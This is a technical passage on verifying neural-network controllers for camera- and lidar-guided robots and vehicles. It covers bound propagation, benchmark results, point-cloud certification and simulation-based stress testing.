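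Splitting the inputs works well if the network includes a surrogate, because the network's inputs are then a few state variables and latents. It is infeasible for a set of images in which every pixel varies separately. Halving the range of each of TaxiNet's 216,000 pixel values once would create 2^216,000 parts. For such sets, verifiers split the network's units instead.

### What NP-completeness implies

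Deciding whether any input in a box makes a ReLU network break a linear requirement is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is as hard as a large family of scheduling, routing and logic problems. Nobody knows a method that always solves these problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

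The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With true as 1 and false as 0, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) returns 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true, so an input of 0s and 1s satisfies the formula if all such units return 0. The network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x. This expression is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero rules out the intermediate values.

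*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas along these lines. The networks have at most 100 inputs and about 35,000 parameters. The organisers know the right answer to each in advance, so they can catch verifiers that return wrong answers.

If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, any sound method that is fast on every network must return inconclusive bounds on some of them. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. Another benchmark in the competition comes from six image classifiers that had undergone certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 questions about small changes to single images. The other 2,994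 timed out, including 14% of the questions about one of the classifiers.

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes its outputs as well as on what they are. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it returns the same outputs but has more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. Conversely, a designer can choose a network that is easy to verify.

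### How the number of pixels loosens a bound

Suppose each pixel may change by one brightness level, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Consider a single linear unit that receives d pixel values and gives each a weight of +1/√d or −1/√d. Its output changes most if every pixel with a positive weight gets brighter and every pixel with a negative weight gets darker. The change is then

d · (1/√d) · (1/255) = √d/255.

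This is 0.04 for the 128 pixels in the shrunken TaxiNet image and 1.8 for the 216,000 values in the full image. If the pixels change randomly and independently, most of the changes cancel, and the standard deviation of the output is at most 1/255, or about 0.004, for any image size.

A change of 1.8 is very large for this unit. If someone replaced the whole image with random static, each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1, the output would typically vary by only about 0.3. The worst case within a barely visible change is six times larger because 216,000 pixels move in exactly the pattern of the weights.

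The calculation is exact for the set it describes, since every one of those arrays is in the box. But the box describes a camera's behavior loosely, because real pixel values tend to change together, as they do when a cloud passes. If the whole scene gets one level brighter, the unit's output doesn't change when it has as many positive weights as negative ones, but it changes by the full 1.8 when all its weights are positive. A verifier therefore can't simply discount the worst case for large images, and it needs information about which pixel changes occur together.

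A surrogate captures how pixels vary together, because it computes every pixel from the same few numbers. Linear relaxation can use this information because it tracks how each state variable affects different pixels, so the effects of a small movement can cancel in the next layer. Interval propagation loses the information at the image layer, where it turns the surrogate's images back into a box that lets each pixel vary independently.

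### How errors grow over a run

The same loss of information does more damage in a closed loop, where each computed set is the starting point for the next. Take a system with one state variable x, whose controller returns the action −0.1x at every step:

next x = x − 0.1x = 0.9x.

The system steadily approaches zero. If x starts between −1 and 1, then after 20 steps it is within 0.9^20 (about 0.12) of zero.

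Suppose a verifier bounds the action separately from the state. If x lies between −1 and 1 and the action between −0.1 and 0.1, adding the two ranges gives a range of −1.1 to 1.1 for the next x. This range is too wide because it includes cases where x is at the edge and the controller pushes it further out. The computed range grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. After 20 steps it is 6.7 times its original width and about 55 times the true width at that step.

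Splitting the starting set tightens the bounds only slowly. The engineer would need 55 starting intervals to make each computed range no wider than the true final set. With four state variables that behaved this way, the engineer would need about nine million boxes.

Linear relaxation usually preserves the link between state and action only approximately. Suppose its bound on the action is too wide on each side by a fraction c of the largest possible |x|. The range of x is then multiplied by 0.9 + c at each step. After 20 steps, it shrinks to 0.36 times its original size if c = 0.05, but grows to 2.7 times if c = 0.15. A modest difference in how tightly a verifier bounds the network can therefore determine whether it can prove anything about the whole run.

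Cai and colleagues measured the effect in the taxiing system, starting from a single grid cell. When they bounded the steering separately from the state, 55 cells appeared reachable after two control steps. Keeping the link between steering and state reduced this to 40, and following both steps without rounding to whole cells in between reduced it to 25.

α,β-CROWN could not be used for the taxiing system. Its first rough bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, the angle at which the tangent in the equations of motion becomes infinite, so it returned no finite bounds for the next heading. Exact star sets were feasible instead because the taxiing network is moderate in size and uses only ReLU units. Exact analysis was infeasible for the braking system, which has larger networks and other nonlinear functions.

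### Four methods on the same systems

Geng and colleagues compared four ways of bounding a surrogate and controller together, using the same starting boxes and 20 steps for each. Based on their layer sizes, the two networks have about 68,000 parameters in total. "LiRPA" here is a form of linear relaxation that avoids a separate backward pass for every pixel. Each entry gives the average width of the computed range for the safety margin, followed by the time per box.

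| System | Intervals | LiRPA | CROWN | Approximate star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.695; 0.07 s | 0.013; 0.81 s | 0.010; 53 s | 0.010; 894 s |
| MountainCar | 0.315; 0.08 s | 0.171; 1.1 s | 0.143; 71 s | 0.161; 767 s |
| Pendulum | 1.533; 0.10 s | 0.847; 1.1 s | 0.545; 74 s | 0.571; 373 s |
| Braking car | 1.960; 0.13 s | 0.624; 1.9 s | 0.231; 98 s | 0.205; 149 s |

On CartPole, star sets took nearly 13,000 times as long as intervals and gave a range about 70 times narrower. Their ranges were no tighter than CROWN's on CartPole and slightly looser on MountainCar and Pendulum, so the extra time doesn't always produce a tighter range. These averages cover only ten boxes per system, and the boxes differ tenfold in width, so the results for single boxes vary widely.

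A proof about a whole starting set needs thousands of such calculations, which rules out the slowest methods. Intervals, the fastest method, checked about 133,000 boxes in 800 seconds for CartPole and 68,000 in 400 seconds for Pendulum, but did not settle any part of either starting set. In the same time, LiRPA checked about a tenth as many boxes and left 27% of the CartPole set and 23% of the Pendulum set undecided. On the braking system with four varying quantities, both methods left almost nine tenths of the starting set undecided.

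Geng and colleagues also measured where the looseness came from. They compared the set LiRPA computed with one based on 4,096 simulated runs and with one computed from the nearly exact range of actions, so that only the equations of motion added looseness. On average, the surrogate and controller networks caused 67% to 78% of the excess width, depending on the system. Their share was 36% to 62% for the smallest boxes and 83% to 96% for the largest. Small boxes contain similar images, so straight lines describe the networks well there. They measured the two networks together, so the results don't show how much of the excess comes from drawing the image and how much from reading it.

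Because the networks cause most of the excess, an engineer can gain more by choosing where to split than by refining the equations of motion. Geng and colleagues halved the box along each state variable in turn, simulated one run from the centre of each half, and added up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs. They then split along the variable with the largest total. In CartPole, this was often the cart's speed. The speed isn't visible in a single image, but it determines what the camera will see a moment later. This rule left 8% of CartPole's starting set undecided, compared with 22% when the program halved every variable. A rule based only on the current image never split the speed and left 86% undecided.

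### Attention layers

Many recent vision networks, including the transformers on which vision-language-action models are built, use attention layers. These layers combine information from different parts of an image, using weights that the network computes from the image. They therefore multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear bounds on their product are −1 and 1 when both numbers are zero, although the product is 0. For a ReLU with the same input range, the bounds at zero are at most 0.5 apart if the lower line passes through zero.

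Akinwande and colleagues measured how much computation this takes in the colour version of the braking benchmark. They allowed their verifier about ten hours on one graphics card for each of three perception heads, the networks that estimate the distance to the obstacle from the image. Each run started from a block of 10 by 10 cells.

| Perception head | Parameters | Cells verified | GPU-hours | Average distance error |
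|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 9.75 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 9.91 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 9.67 | 0.166 m |

The convolutional head and the small attention head are similar in size and equally accurate, so attention itself seems to make the network slightly more than twice as hard to verify. Making the attention head 15 times larger made verification another five or six times harder, but the largest head also more than halved the distance error. An engineer who picks the head that is easiest to verify would therefore get a car that judges distances less accurately.

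With the largest head, a proof takes almost one GPU-hour per cell, so proving about 6,500 safe cells would take more than 6,000 GPU-hours. This is only a rough estimate because some cells are much harder than others. The images are 32 by 32 pixels.

### The networks in VNN-COMP 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition shows what sizes of network the verification community works on. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. These are some of the vision networks that Ladner and colleagues list:

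| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | classify photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |
| TinyImageNet | classify small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| MetaRoom | recognise indoor objects as the camera moves | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 |
| Traffic signs | recognise road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 |
| Vision transformer | classify tiny photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |

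The list includes networks that the organisers set questions about, whether or not any tool answered them. The questions also cover very small sets of images. Some of the 18 questions about VGGNet16, the largest network in the table, let only one pixel change. In MetaRoom, the benchmark closest to robotics, typical camera movements are 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot moves between any two images.

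The vision transformers are small because their designers cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. They classify about 60% of images correctly on the ten-class task they were trained for. The competition's object detector is likewise a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core network.

Mitra and colleagues' survey mentions vision networks with billions of parameters. A robot policy with one billion parameters would be seven times the size of VGGNet16 and about 13,000 times the size of the larger vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to a vision-language-action model's. The competition's questions about image classifiers also concern a single pass through the network, while the braking benchmark runs for 238 steps, with one pass through the perception network at each step.

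Some tools already offer weaker guarantees so they can handle larger networks. NNV, for instance, includes a method based on conformal prediction that works better on large networks and inputs but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Whether faster hardware and better methods will close the gap

Verification tools have improved quickly. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), on the competition for closed-loop systems, notes that returning tools had become up to ten times faster. Akinwande and colleagues combined forward and backward analysis to settle all the greyscale braking cells that Cai and colleagues had left open.

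Writing a verifier has also become easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck in two months, and it took second place in VNN-COMP 2026. The tool mostly combines known techniques, which suggests that good engineering can still improve verifiers without new mathematics.

The same results also show how quickly computing time rises. In the greyscale braking benchmark, the first 80% of cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% took 880. Analysing several steps at once should keep errors from building up, but it barely helped, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why. In the closed-loop competition, two years after those large speed-ups, the tools could settle nearly the same systems as the year before.

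Faster hardware helps least with the hardest cases. If each additional unstable unit doubles the work, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units in the same time. The networks are also growing, with an estimated thirtyfold increase between two versions of Tesla's driving system, for example.

Designing the network for verification looks more promising than waiting for faster computers, but it lowers accuracy. Of the six classifiers from certified training, the most accurate one labels 85% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for 60% of the test images that the label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to two brightness levels. For a classifier with the same architecture but trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures are 58% and 35%. The more accurate classifier also had the most timeouts.

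Full proofs for small, purpose-built vision networks in simple systems will likely need less computation in future. Policies with billions of parameters are several orders of magnitude larger than these networks, linear bounds on attention are poor, and errors grow over hundreds of steps. Better relaxations would have to overcome all three problems, and no published result comes close.

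## How point clouds differ from images

A lidar measures distance directly, so no network has to infer it from pixels, and shadows, low sun and paint affect a lidar-based controller less than a camera-based one. But laser scans have faults that images don't, and the networks that process these scans need different bounds.

Lidar data comes as either a list of distances or a point cloud. A flat scanner sends out rays in fixed directions and returns one distance per ray, so the list has a fixed length and order. A ray that hits nothing within range gets the maximum distance. Converting the distances and directions into coordinates gives an unordered point cloud, which usually leaves out the rays that had no echo. A depth camera's grid also has holes where the measurement failed. Below, the proofs about moving robots use lists of distances, and the proofs about recognising objects use points.

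### One ray and one wall

Suppose a robot stands at a distance D from a long straight wall, and a ray leaves it at an angle φ from the shortest line to the wall. That line, the ray and the wall form a right-angled triangle in which the ray is the longest side. The reading r is therefore

r = D / cos φ.

This is the sensor map for one ray, and it contains neither lighting nor colour. The robot's position determines D, and its heading determines φ.

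If a wall is D = 1 m away, the reading is 1 m for a ray perpendicular to it (φ = 0), 2 m at φ = 60 degrees and 3.86 m at 75 degrees. If the robot turns so that φ increases by one degree, the reading grows by 0.15 mm at φ = 0 but by 27 cm at 75 degrees. A slight uncertainty in heading therefore becomes a large uncertainty in distance when a ray runs almost parallel to a wall. In *Case Study*, an attempt to verify a small racing car, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) name this as a difficulty for reachability analysis.

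Now suppose the wall ends 1 m to the side, and a parallel wall stands behind it, 3 m from the robot. The ray hits the near wall as long as D · tan φ is at most 1 m, or up to 45 degrees. At that angle the reading is 1 / cos 45° = 1.41 m. Just beyond it, the ray passes the wall's end and the reading jumps to 3 / cos 45° = 4.24 m. The reading at 45 degrees can make the same jump if the robot moves a millimetre sideways without turning.

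If the robot's position is known only to within a centimetre, the verifier has to allow for both readings. It could use one interval from 1.41 to 4.24 m, but most distances in that interval are impossible. Treating the two readings as separate cases is more precise, but each case can split again at the next time step. Camera pixel values also jump at edges, including the edges of shadows and painted lines. The lidar's advantage is that a simple formula gives its reading on either side of each jump.

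### Dividing the floor into regions

If the robot never turns, cos φ is constant for each ray. D changes linearly with the robot's position, so the reading does too, until the ray passes a corner. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) base a proof method on this linearity in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*. Their robot has linear equations of motion, moves among straight-edged obstacles, and is controlled by a ReLU network that receives the lidar scan.

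One verification method divides the floor into regions in which each ray of the robot's scan always hits the same obstacle edge. A program finds the borders by drawing a line from every obstacle corner, backwards along each ray direction, until it meets an obstacle. Within a region, the scan is a linear function of the robot's position, so a solver can decide exactly whether the network could steer the robot from one region into another in a single step. The program then works backwards from the regions that contain obstacles, as Katz and colleagues did with TaxiNet's cells, and marks every region from which the robot could reach them. A robot that starts in an unmarked region never collides.

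With 12 corners, 8 rays produced 137 regions and 298 rays produced 142,487. Computing the larger division took 87 seconds, but analysing the network was much slower. For a network with 80 hidden neurons in two layers, the preparatory analysis of a single region took between 54 and 216 seconds. At the average of about two minutes, analysing 142,487 regions would take about 200 days. This estimate is probably too high, because smaller regions tend to be easier to analyse, but it leaves out the checks between pairs of regions. Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately and did not report a complete proof with 298 rays.

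The fixed heading suits a drone that always faces the same way, but not a car. The method also assumes that every reading is exact, and Sun and colleagues leave sensor uncertainty to future work.

### A racing car in a hallway

Ivanov and colleagues let the vehicle turn. Their car drives at up to about 2.4 m/s through hallways with right-angled turns, and its state is its two position coordinates, speed and heading. Near a turn, a ray can hit any of four walls. The lidar model compares the ray's direction with the directions of the two corners to find which wall the ray hits, then applies the cosine formula.

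The full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. The researchers used 21, 41 or 61 of them and trained networks to steer from the distances alone. The networks had two hidden layers and were trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range across the hallway and must stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. The tool Verisig analysed this range in pieces between 0.1 and 0.5 cm wide.

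Seven of the 12 controllers with 21 rays passed verification. With 41 rays, the smaller network passed on 98 of 100 pieces, and verification of the other two pieces had not finished after 24 hours. Verification of the larger network with 41 rays and both networks with 61 rays did not finish within the time limits. The often-quoted limit of about 40 rays is therefore based on one nearly complete proof.

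Verisig used only about a tenth of its computing time to analyze the network. It used the rest on the car's motion and the lidar model, which Ivanov and colleagues consider the harder part. They explain that the work grows exponentially with the number of rays, because each wall a ray might hit is a separate case. A formula for the sensor map makes a proof possible, but analyzing that formula can still take more computing time than analyzing the network.

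### What happened on the real car

The researchers then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each of the 12 controllers made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The table groups the controllers by training algorithm and neurons per hidden layer.

| Controllers | Verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
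|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 neurons | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 neurons | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

A shiny surface can deflect a ray so that no echo returns. The scanner then reports the maximum distance, as it does for open space, so a shiny wall can look like a gap. With uncovered surfaces, one of the two verified DDPG controllers was safe in none of its ten runs and the other in two. The third DDPG controller, which Verisig could not verify, was safe in eight.

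With the reflective surfaces covered, the seven verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the five unverified ones in 90%. Ivanov and colleagues write that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour under these conditions, but the difference is too small to support the claim that verified controllers are safer than unverified ones. The results do suggest that the lidar model is fairly accurate without reflections, although lidar faults caused crashes even in these runs.

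When the researchers removed five rays near the turn in simulation, four of the controllers stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. The controllers' ranking roughly matched their behaviour on the real car, so a simple model of missing rays reproduced much of the problem. But the researchers could not train a controller that coped with such faults.

### Later proofs with lidar

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) also studies the racing car and adds uniform random noise to each of 21 rays. These small errors don't resemble a reflection, which replaces a correct distance with the maximum one. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) comes closer to the real fault by comparing the scan predicted from geometry with real scans, in which reflections appear as gaps. Mitra and colleagues list this paper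 as using noise models built from data.

Another approach is to verify the controller while the robot is moving. In a Turtlebot study also titled *Case Study* (2024), a small wheeled robot navigates by lidar alone while the tool POLAR-Express computes its reachable sets. Such a calculation can start from the robot's current situation instead of covering every possible start, but it has to finish before the robot moves on.

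The racing-car study appears to be the most recent closed-loop verification of a lidar-only robot, so work on lidar has progressed more slowly than work on cameras. Mitra and colleagues leave lidar out of their system model for simplicity. Verification tools have improved since the racing-car study. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early combinations of network analysis with tools such as Flow\*, which Verisig uses, often produced large over-approximation errors. It is unclear how many lidar rays a current tool could handle on the same track.

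### Networks that ignore the order of points

A network for point clouds should give the same answer when the same points arrive in a different order. PointNet, a widely used design, achieves this by applying one small network g to every point separately. It then takes the largest value of each output over all points:

feature k = max over all points p of g_k(p).

Global max pooling takes the maximum of each feature over all the points. The result doesn't depend on the order of the points, and the formula works for any number of them. The rest of the network uses only these pooled features.

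Max pooling is difficult to bound because it combines so many values. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two values, x₁ between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. An earlier method uses the constant 1 as the upper bound on their maximum, which ignores how the maximum depends on x₂, so the analysis of later layers can't use that dependence to cancel terms. The paper's bound is 0.25 + 0.75·x₂, which falls to 0.25 when x₂ is 0. Calculating such bounds for thousands of values at once takes too much computation, so the paper's tool, 3DCertify, finds the maximum in groups of at most ten and then combines the groups.

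### Proofs about rotated objects

A point cloud is easier to rotate than an image. If an object turns by an angle θ about the vertical axis, a point at (x, y, z) moves to

(x·cos θ − y·sin θ, x·sin θ + y·cos θ, z).

3DCertify replaces the sine and cosine with straight lines and adds a margin for the error. Over a range of 2 degrees, the lines are off by at most about 0.00015 times a point's distance from the axis. The tool passes the resulting limits on each point through the network and checks whether the classification stays the same.

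Lorenz and colleagues tested PointNet on 100 objects from ModelNet40, a collection with 40 categories such as tables and aeroplanes, using 64 points per object. With their method, 3DCertify, they proved that rotating an object by up to 60 degrees either way about the vertical axis would not change PointNet's answer for 95.7% of the objects it had classified correctly. With simple intervals, they could prove this for only 54.3%. For rotations of up to 5 degrees about all three axes together, they could prove it for 58.7% with 3DCertify and for none with intervals.

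These results rely on splitting the angles into steps of 2 degrees. One axis with a range of ±60 degrees needs 60 pieces, but three axes with that range would need 216,000. The three-axis result is low partly because the bounds are looser and partly because some of the properties are false, so no verifier could prove them. Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack that fooled a network in 95% of cases with three-axis rotations of less than 3 degrees.

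The proved share also fell as the number of points grew. For rotations of up to 3 degrees about one axis, without splitting, it dropped from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024. Each point count had its own trained network, so the looser pooling bounds may not explain the whole drop. Certified training can offset the drop. When every point could move independently by about 1% of the object's size, the proved share was 94.9% for a 2,048-point network with certified training. Its accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 86.1% for a 256-point network with ordinary training.

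When an object such as a car turns, a lidar records different points, because it captures only the near side and the turn hides some surfaces and reveals others. Rotating a point cloud keeps the same points, so it doesn't reproduce this change. The proof also concerns a single object that other software has already separated from the rest of the scene.

### Missing and added points

Allowing each point to move within a small box doesn't account for scans with missing points. If any 10 of 1,024 points may be missing, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible clouds. Max pooling helps because it keeps only the largest value of each feature, so deleting a point that supplies none of those values changes nothing. If up to m points may disappear, each feature stays between its (m + 1)th largest value and its largest value over all the points. This bound is easy to compute but may be loose, because it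 lets every feature lose its own m largest values, even if those values come from more than m points in total.

Added points are more troublesome. A single false point, perhaps from a raindrop or a reflection, can raise several features at once. To bound the effect, a verifier must find the largest value of g over every place a false point could appear. Average pooling would limit the influence of each point, but in tests by Lorenz and colleagues it usually lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

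Lorenz and colleagues mention separate work that certifies networks against a few added or deleted points. It is based on randomised smoothing, which runs a network on many randomly altered copies of an input and uses the most common answer. The guarantees are probabilistic and don't cover rotations. A successor, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025), certifies against changes that keep the combined movement of all points within a limit, and reports better certified robustness on the ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN datasets. These certificates apply to recognising an object in one cloud, but a robot's scans change at every step, and the same window or wet floor can remove returns from many scans in a row.

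### Training on simulated depth data

Simulators can compute distances exactly, but a robot experiment in *StereoEngine* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that accurate geometry is not enough to simulate depth data well. The researchers trained two existing policies for a two-armed robot on point clouds from a simulator. To imitate sensor noise, they shifted every point at random, with a standard deviation of 4 mm along each axis. The tasks were stacking two bowls, lifting two bottles and placing a bowl on a plate.

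Both policies failed in all 20 real trials of every task, for a total of 120 failures. When the researchers instead trained the policies on realistic pairs of left and right images that a video model generated from simulated movements, one policy succeeded in 39 of 60 trials and the other in 27. Changing the amount of random noise in the point clouds did not meaningfully improve the results.

Chen and colleagues attribute the score of zero on every task to the structure of real depth errors, such as missing regions, distorted edges and dropouts that depend on the material. Glass lets much of the sensor's light through, a shiny surface deflects it, and a dark one may absorb so much that too little returns to measure. Moving each point by a few millimetres reproduces none of these effects. The explanation is plausible, but the point clouds served as the baseline for a new method, and Chen and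 colleagues report no version trained on real point clouds. The zero score could therefore also come from some other mismatch between the simulated and real inputs.

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that plans a robot's actions from partial point clouds. The paper lists perception noise (which can include depth errors), mismatched controllers and inaccurate physics among the reasons a robot may behave differently in simulation. After a failure, the method rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the action. If the simulated outcome differs from the real one, the method attributes the failure to the gap between simulation and reality, but this comparison alone doesn't identify which of the three causes was responsible.

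### Whether adding lidar makes a system easier to verify

Replacing a camera with lidar can make a proof easier in a building with known walls. The ray formula is exact apart from sensor faults, and the input is 21 distances, far fewer than TaxiNet's 216,000 pixel values. On a street, the engineer would still need the position and shape of every pedestrian, parked car and branch to calculate the scan. Lighting hardly affects the scan, but materials do because they determine which rays return.

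A system that adds lidar to a camera still has the camera's sensor map. If one network receives both the image and the scan, its action still depends on the image, so a verifier must bound the effect of both. The combined system may well be safer on the road, since lidar works in darkness and glare, but it is harder to analyse than a system with lidar alone.

A separate emergency brake could make the proof easier. Suppose it ignores the camera and stops the car whenever a ray hits an obstacle in the car's path within stopping distance. A car moving at 2.4 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 0.72 m to stop, plus 0.24 m if the brake reacts a tenth of a second late. An engineer could then prove, without analysing the camera or its network, that the car stops before reaching a stationary obstacle.

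This brake could use all 1,081 rays because it needs no neural network. At a distance of 1 m, neighbouring rays are about 4 mm apart. If the racing car's 21 rays are evenly spaced, they are about 20 cm apart at the same distance and could miss a table leg. The verified controllers could work with so few rays because their model contained only long walls.

The proof about the brake would still assume that every obstacle in the car's path returns at least one ray. A glass door may return none. The racing car crashed because of lidar faults even after the researchers had covered most of the reflective surfaces. An engineer would have to measure how often the surfaces the vehicle will meet fail to return rays, and that estimate would again depend on a sample.

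## How stress testing in a simulator finds failures

Proofs about vision-based controllers cover small networks in simple scenes, and physical robots cannot be tested in enough situations to cover the rest. Engineers therefore also run the complete controller, with its full-sized network, in a simulator that renders the camera images. In stress testing, they make the simulated conditions deliberately difficult, either to find failures or to estimate how often they occur. A method that is good at finding failures may give no estimate of how common they are.

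### How many runs show that failures are rare

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. An engineer who has observed n such runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The limit is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

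The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up from 2.996. So 300 runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 1%, and showing a rate below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. One failure among the n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did this kind of calculation for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a failure, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report. The 3/n rule gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars that averaged 25 miles per hour and never stopped would need 12.6 years to drive that far.

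Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that this is true when accident-free mileage is the only evidence. He adds that the argument assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. A large software update breaks that assumption, so strictly the mileage count has to start again.

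Simulated runs are much faster to collect. Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 6 seconds to simulate one TaxiNet run on one graphics card. At that speed, three million runs would take 208 days, or about two days on a hundred cards. But the 3/n rule also requires the runs to be a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. With simulated runs, the bound holds only for the mix of scenes the engineer programmed.

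### Falsification step by step

Falsification is a search for one run in which the system breaks its safety requirement. It needs no formula for the sensor map and no bounds on the network, because it only observes what the simulated robot does. The search goes as follows:

1. Describe the scene by a short list of parameters. For TaxiNet, these could be the aircraft's starting position and heading, the hour of the day and the cloud cover.
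2. Simulate one run of the closed loop.
3. Score the run by its margin, the smallest distance to the unsafe set at any time. For TaxiNet, the margin is the minimum of 10 − |p| over the run.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next scene, and go back to step 2. Stop when a margin reaches zero or the computing time runs out.

The margin distinguishes between runs that all end safely. Suppose one aircraft stays 6 m from the edge and another comes within 0.4 m of it. Both runs would get the same pass-or-fail score, but the smaller margin in the second is a reason to look for a failure in similar scenes.

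This works if the margin shrinks gradually as the scene gets more dangerous. It works less well for failures with a sudden cause. If a misleading object is visible only from a few positions, runs that start elsewhere may have large margins even though a failure is nearby.

### Choosing the next scene

Random search draws each scene independently, without using the scores. It is simple, and many computers can share the work without communicating. But if 1 scene in 10,000 leads to a failure, it takes 10,000 runs on average to find one.

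Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For any untested scene, this model predicts a margin μ and gives an uncertainty σ, which grows with the distance from tested scenes. A common rule is to simulate the scene with the lowest value of

μ − κ·σ,

where κ sets how much the search favours unexplored regions. With κ = 2, a scene with a predicted margin of 5 m and an uncertainty of 3 m scores −1. It goes ahead of one with a predicted margin of 3 m and an uncertainty of 0.5 m, which scores 2. The method suits slow simulators, because it can find a failure in tens or hundreds of runs, but the statistical model becomes unreliable when there are more than a few dozen parameters.

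Chakraborty and Bansal argue that searches of this kind depend on a compact description of the images, which is hard to obtain for complex colour scenes. This is a problem for a search over the images themselves. A search over scene parameters avoids it because the simulator turns the parameters into images, but it can find only failures that the parameters can express. For example, if no parameter represents dirt on the lens, the search cannot find failures caused by it.

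Adaptive stress testing is for disturbances that change during the run. If a gust and a camera disturbance can each change at every one of 200 time steps, the scene has 400 parameters, too many for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent that chooses the disturbances step by step. The opponent receives a large reward if the robot fails and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, usually based on the logarithm of its probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the training favours the most likely way to fail over an improbable combination of extreme gusts. It may still settle on a less likely failure, since reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the best solution.

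Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur. The engineer draws scenes from a distribution Q in which dangerous scenes are much more common than in the real distribution P. To correct for this, the engineer counts each failure in scene x as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, then averages over all runs to estimate the failure probability under P.

Suppose TaxiNet failed only when a single disturbance, drawn from a standard normal distribution, exceeded 4.75. That would happen about once in a million runs. Estimating that probability to within about 10% by random sampling would take 100 million runs. If the engineer instead draws the disturbance from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, about half the runs fail, and 540 runs give the same precision.

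The example is far easier than any real case because the engineer already knows where the failures are. If Q rarely produces scenes from some failure region, the estimate will usually be too low, and the engineer won't be able to tell from the results. With many parameters, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) can also vary so much that a few runs largely determine the average. The engineer also needs to know P, and there is no agreed probability distribution for glare, worn paint or parked vehicles.

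Bayesian optimisation and adaptive stress testing don't produce such an estimate. They concentrate on dangerous scenes without correcting for that focus, so the share of runs that fail depends on both the robot and how well the search works. If a guided search of 10,000 runs finds no failures, the engineer can't apply the 3/n rule, because the runs weren't a random sample. The search may have concentrated on the wrong region.

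### One image per state

Chakraborty and Bansal computed a backward reachable tube instead of searching for single failures. To compute it, they used the controller's response to one simulated image per grid point.

The tube calculation saves time by reusing images. Simulating a separate run from every grid point means rendering a new sequence of images for each run, even though neighbouring runs pass through almost the same places. The tube calculation renders each place once, then uses the stored actions to work out where the runs lead.

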